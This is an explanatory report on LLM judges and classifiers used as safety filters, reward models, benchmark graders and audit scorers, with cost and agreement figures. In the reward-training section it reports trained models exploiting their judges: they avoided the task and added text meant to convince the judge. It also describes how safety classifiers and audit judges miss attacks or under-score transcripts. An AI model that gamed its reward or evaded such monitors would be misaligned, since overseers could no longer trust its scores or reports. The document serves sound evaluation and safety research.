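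Computation is the other constraint. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking every message with an LLM as capable as the one answering could double the cost. Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's first published filter against requests for help with weapons, added 23% to computation and refused 0.38% of live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced the added computation. In the table, the computation added by the older design is set to 100, and a serious attack is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

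| Design | Added computation | Live traffic refused | Serious attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier for prompts, another for replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if flagged | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier if flagged | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

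The two-classifier cascade costs c₁ + d·c₂. The small classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one and passes about 10% of traffic to it, so the cascade costs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost, so further savings had to come from a cheaper first classifier.

A probe is such a judge. It computes a weighted sum of activations the chat model has already produced while handling the message, so no second model has to read the text. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Anthropic's probe runs while the model writes its reply and averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd token does not set off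 an alarm. If the older design really added 23%, the design with the probe adds less than 1%.

In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of messages to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Out of a million messages, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals, or about a hundred second checks for every refusal. Most of these checks only use some extra computation. A harmful message that the first judge misses gets no second check, so Anthropic set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its own test data.

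The probe also made somewhat different mistakes from the larger classifier. Its scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the small classifier's scores did, and combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This is more encouraging than the shared errors of LLM judges and decision models, although the researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data.

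The probe design's savings in computation are clearer than its gains in safety. One success in 198,000 attempts is too few to show that it is safer than the two earlier designs, and it refused slightly more traffic than either.

Google uses probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which a probe decides the clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the rest. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design. The methods also did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

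A badly placed threshold can remove much of a cascade's speed advantage. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a toxicity filter with a threshold of 0.15. When the filter forwarded messages scoring within 0.05 of the threshold, it took 58.6 milliseconds. Widening this margin to 0.15 stretched the doubtful range from 0 to 0.30, so most messages went to the slowest stage and the time rose to 74.5 milliseconds.

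OpenAI's reasoning classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, reads a written policy and reasons before it labels a text. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) says that such a model can be too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal version checks. In some cases it also sends the user the reply immediately and runs the reasoning classifier in the background, so that it can still intervene. The user may read a harmful answer before it does.

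OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from the written policy. It recommends the reasoning model for subtle subjects, for risks with too few labelled examples, and where good explanations matter more than speed. A reasoning model suits a new policy well, because a team can change the policy text the same day instead of collecting new labels. A direct classifier is the better starting point for an established policy with a strict limit on false alarms.

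### Rewards in training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several attempts at each prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. With 512 prompts, 16 attempts at each and ten criteria, one training step needs 81,920 verdicts on 8,192 outputs. These are the costs with the prices and token counts of the earlier ten-criterion example:

| Judge | One step | 1,000 steps |
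|---|---|---|
| Jev (a decision model) | $1.24 | $1,240 |
| GPT-6 Luna, joint call, verdicts only | $3.77 | $3,770 |
| GPT-6 Luna, joint call with reasoning | $9.91 | $9,910 |
| GPT-6 Luna, separate calls with reasoning | $38.17 | $38,170 |

Time can be a tighter constraint than money. OpenAI's highest rate limit for GPT-5.6 Luna is 30,000 requests a minute. If the limit for GPT-6 Luna is the same, grading one training step takes at least 16 seconds with joint calls and at least 2.7 minutes with separate calls. Over 1,000 steps, that adds up to about 5 hours with joint calls or 46 hours with separate calls, during which expensive training hardware may sit idle.

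Comparing attempts in pairs is slower still, because 16 attempts make 120 pairs. Liu and colleagues found that, with eight attempts per prompt, training with a judge that compared pairs took about six times as long as training with one that scored each attempt separately.

Random errors do limited harm in training, because over many steps they push the model in no particular direction. Consistent errors are much worse. Suppose all 16 attempts at a prompt are bad, but the judge gives a reward of 1 to the one that contains a certain phrase and 0 to the rest. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the attempt with the phrase gets +3.9 and the others get −0.26 each. Training then makes the phrase more common, which gives the judge more chances to make the same mistake.

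Liu and colleagues tested this with the Qwen3 judges they had trained to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's verdicts. They used each judge's scores, from 0 to 9, to train the small models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B for up to 1,200 steps. Then gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge, scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. A model that scored well with its own judge but badly with gpt-oss-120b had exploited its judge.

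Every judge without reasoning, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, failed this test. The trained models' scores from their own judge rose, usually to the maximum, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model did not prevent it.

With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. The table shows these results beside each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) before the judge was used in training.

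| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Trained models exploited the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | No |

Agreement on a fixed test set did not predict which judges would work in training. The 14B judge with a rubric had the highest agreement but failed, while the 4B reasoning judge had the lowest and passed. Training pushes a model toward unusual outputs that the judge scores too highly, which a test set of ordinary outputs does not cover.

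However, when the researchers read about 100 outputs from the Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it consistently avoided the task and added text meant to convince the judge that it had responded well. They rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b several times to prevent this, but it still gave such outputs high scores. So "No" in the table means only that the reference judge's scores did not fall.

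The same outputs also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. The trained Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A version trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both.

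The reasoning judges may have learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, which would explain why outputs that deceived them also deceived it. The result for the 8B judge that learned to reason without copying gpt-oss-120b is consistent with this, since the tricks that worked on that judge did not work on gpt-oss-120b. Shared training cannot explain everything, because GPT-4.1 had no part in training the judges.

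By the reference judge's standard, shortening the judge's reasoning worsened the results. The 8B judge that averaged 43 reasoning tokens was exploited more severely than the one that averaged 200, and models trained with either scored lower on average than those trained with the judge that averaged 982. Long reasoning required a lot of compute. Hosting the reasoning judge took 32 A100 processors, as many as the training itself, for about 120 hours.

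These were small models, and a current frontier judge might notice such outputs. But the experiment is a strong reason not to treat a rising reward from either kind of judge as evidence of improvement. People need to read samples of the outputs throughout training. A few minutes' reading would have revealed a failure that two stronger LLM judges missed.

### Rankings on published benchmarks

A benchmark can use a slow judge because no user is waiting. Random errors mostly cancel over many items, so the main danger is a judge that is more lenient with some systems than with others.

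ResearcherBench, which tests AI systems that search the literature and write reports, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It has 65 questions about AI research and 931 yes-or-no criteria written by experienced researchers. A report's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Rao and Callison-Burch graded three systems' reports with two judges, using a separate call for each criterion, which produced 5,586 verdicts. The last column gives the scores from the benchmark's original judge.

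| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.693 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.703 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.441 |

Gemini 3 Flash cost a fifth to a sixth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ranked the three systems in the same order. This is weak evidence that the cheaper judge is good enough, because two unrelated rankings of three systems would match one time in six. The original judge ranked OpenAI's system first by a narrow margin.

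The size of the gaps also depends on the judge. Gemini's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge but not with Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's lead over Grok was 0.04 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.15 with Gemini 3 Flash. Switching to Gemini 3 Flash raised OpenAI's score by 0.15 and Grok's by only 0.04, so the judges differed in more than overall leniency.

The two judges agreed on 78.5% of individual criteria (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or covering a subject in depth. A benchmark that mostly checks whether a report mentions certain facts can therefore use a cheap judge with less risk than one that checks whether the argument is sound. These figures compare the judges with each other, so they don't show which was closer to the experts' opinion.

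A judge can also give scores that are consistently too high or too low while ranking conversations nearly correctly. On CHARM-100, a 2026 benchmark of 100 chatbot conversations with six criteria each, Gemini 3 Flash gave total scores that averaged 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, but their rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.81. On the four criteria with ordered levels, the judge chose the exact level 38% to 58% of the time and came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Such errors matter little for a ranking but a good deal for a claim such as "the model meets 80% of the standard". The conversations and reference labels are synthetic, so agreement with people on real conversations could differ.

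Averaging does not protect against a judge's errors when someone has trained a model against that judge, as the Arena-Hard result shows. When a benchmark's judge prompt is public, people need to read some of the highest-scoring outputs before a surprising result is published.

### Automated safety audits

Petri is an open-source tool for finding bad behaviour in AI models. An auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user and simulates any software involved, while the target model responds over many turns. A judge then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deceiving the user, sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. Petri's *Scorer* lists 36 default dimensions for an earlier version of the tool.

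In a pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 instructions for the auditor. One transcript for each combination would make 1,554 transcripts and about 56,000 scores. The judge picks out the most worrying transcripts for people to read. Too high a score wastes some of a reviewer's time, but too low a score can mean that nobody reads the transcript.

By default, the judge gives all its scores in one call. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared this with one call per dimension. They looked at evaluation awareness, which is whether the target's output states that it is being tested. One of the researchers rated 65 transcripts on the same scale. Negative bias means the judge's scores were too low.

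| Judge | Calls | Rank correlation with the human ratings | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Separate | 0.815 | 1.60 | −0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Joint | 0.763 | 1.97 | −1.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Separate | 0.701 | 1.52 | −0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | Joint | 0.490 | 2.71 | −2.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | Separate | 0.247 | 2.80 | −1.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | Joint | 0.162 | 3.08 | −2.80 |

Both models that the researchers tested each way did better with separate calls. The gain in correlation is small for a sample of 65 transcripts, but joint calls also gave scores about 0.9 points lower on average with both models, and the scores from separate calls were already too low. Scoring too low is the more harmful error in an audit. Rao and Callison-Burch found no consistent advantage for separate calls with rubrics of two to ten criteria, but a judge may overlook things when it scores a long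 transcript on about forty dimensions in one call. The choice of model mattered far more, since Opus 5 in a joint call was much better than GPT-5.4 in separate calls.

The human ratings have two weaknesses. First, the researcher read the judges' scores and justifications while rating, which may have drawn the ratings towards the judges' scores, even though the judges' names were hidden. Second, of the 352 transcripts, at least one judge had flagged 72, and the 65 transcripts came from those. Nobody rated the other 280, so the test can't show how often all the judges missed the same case.

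Separate calls cost less here than the number of dimensions suggests, because Ahlqvist and colleagues put the transcript before the dimension in the prompt, which lets the provider cache the transcript. At the cache prices in the earlier examples, reading it for forty calls costs about five times as much as reading it for one. They needed separate calls for only two dimensions. They kept the joint call for the overall "concerning" score, because the judge bases that score on the others it gives in the same call.

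The choice of judge can also change which transcripts reviewers read. One dimension measures whether the target wrongly puts a user's wishes above the developer's instructions. In one set of audits of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 as judge never scored this dimension above 4, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored it 5 or higher 17 times. A reviewer who reads every transcript scored 5 or higher would read 17 with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge and none with Claude Opus 5.

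*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) measured agreement among three other judges, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 for compliance with harmful requests, 0.69 for cheating on tasks and 0.75 for sycophancy. GLM's and Kimi's rankings of the transcripts had correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with each other, but MiniMax's had correlations of only 0.60 to 0.73 with theirs. Without human labels, it's unclear whether MiniMax was the one in error, because GLM and Kimi may share the same mistakes.

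An audit team can tolerate a judge that flags too many transcripts, as long as people have time to read them. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts with low scores. If none of 100 such transcripts contains a serious problem, the share of all low-scoring transcripts with a serious problem is probably below 3%.

### Regression tests during development

After changing a prompt or a model, a developer can rerun the same test questions to check that nothing has become worse. Such a regression test may run many times a day, so a slow judge delays every change. The developer mainly wants to know whether the score has moved, and a judge that scores too low can still show that if it is equally strict every time.

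Suppose the share of good answers falls from 80% to 75%, and the judge passes 90% of good answers and no bad ones. The measured share falls from 72% to 67.5%, which is close to the true change. But if the provider updates the judge between the two tests and it then passes 95% of good answers, the second score is 71.3%, and most of the decline is hidden. In a regression test, a small improvement in the judge's accuracy between tests can therefore do more harm than the original error.

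Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, a guide for users of Petri, gives similar advice. It recommends relying on differences between runs instead of absolute scores, and keeping the rubric the same. If the rubric must change, the team should regrade every version with the new one. Petri can rescore saved transcripts without repeating the audit, so a team that keeps its old outputs pays only for the new verdicts. The team can do the same when a provider retires a judge model.

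Clear version numbers are a good reason to choose one judge over another. Arena-Hard-V2 allows either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as its judge, and Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its versions were easier to identify, which made the results easier to reproduce.

Consistency does not help with faults the judge cannot detect. In the earlier example from Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash identified only 14% of the replies that were too long. If a new version of a chatbot raises the share of overlong replies from 10% to 30%, the share of all replies that the judge correctly flags rises only from 1.4% to 4.2%, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. A team can test for such gaps by making some good answers worse and checking that their scores fall.

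Mistral advises trying a judge on 10 to 20 records before using it on thousands, and reading every verdict to check that it is right and that similar inputs get similar scores. This is a good way to find a badly worded criterion, but the sample is too small to measure the judge's accuracy well. Even if all 20 verdicts are right, the true error rate could be as high as 14%. The team should also grade the same outputs twice, as when choosing a reasoning effort, to see how much of a change is noise.
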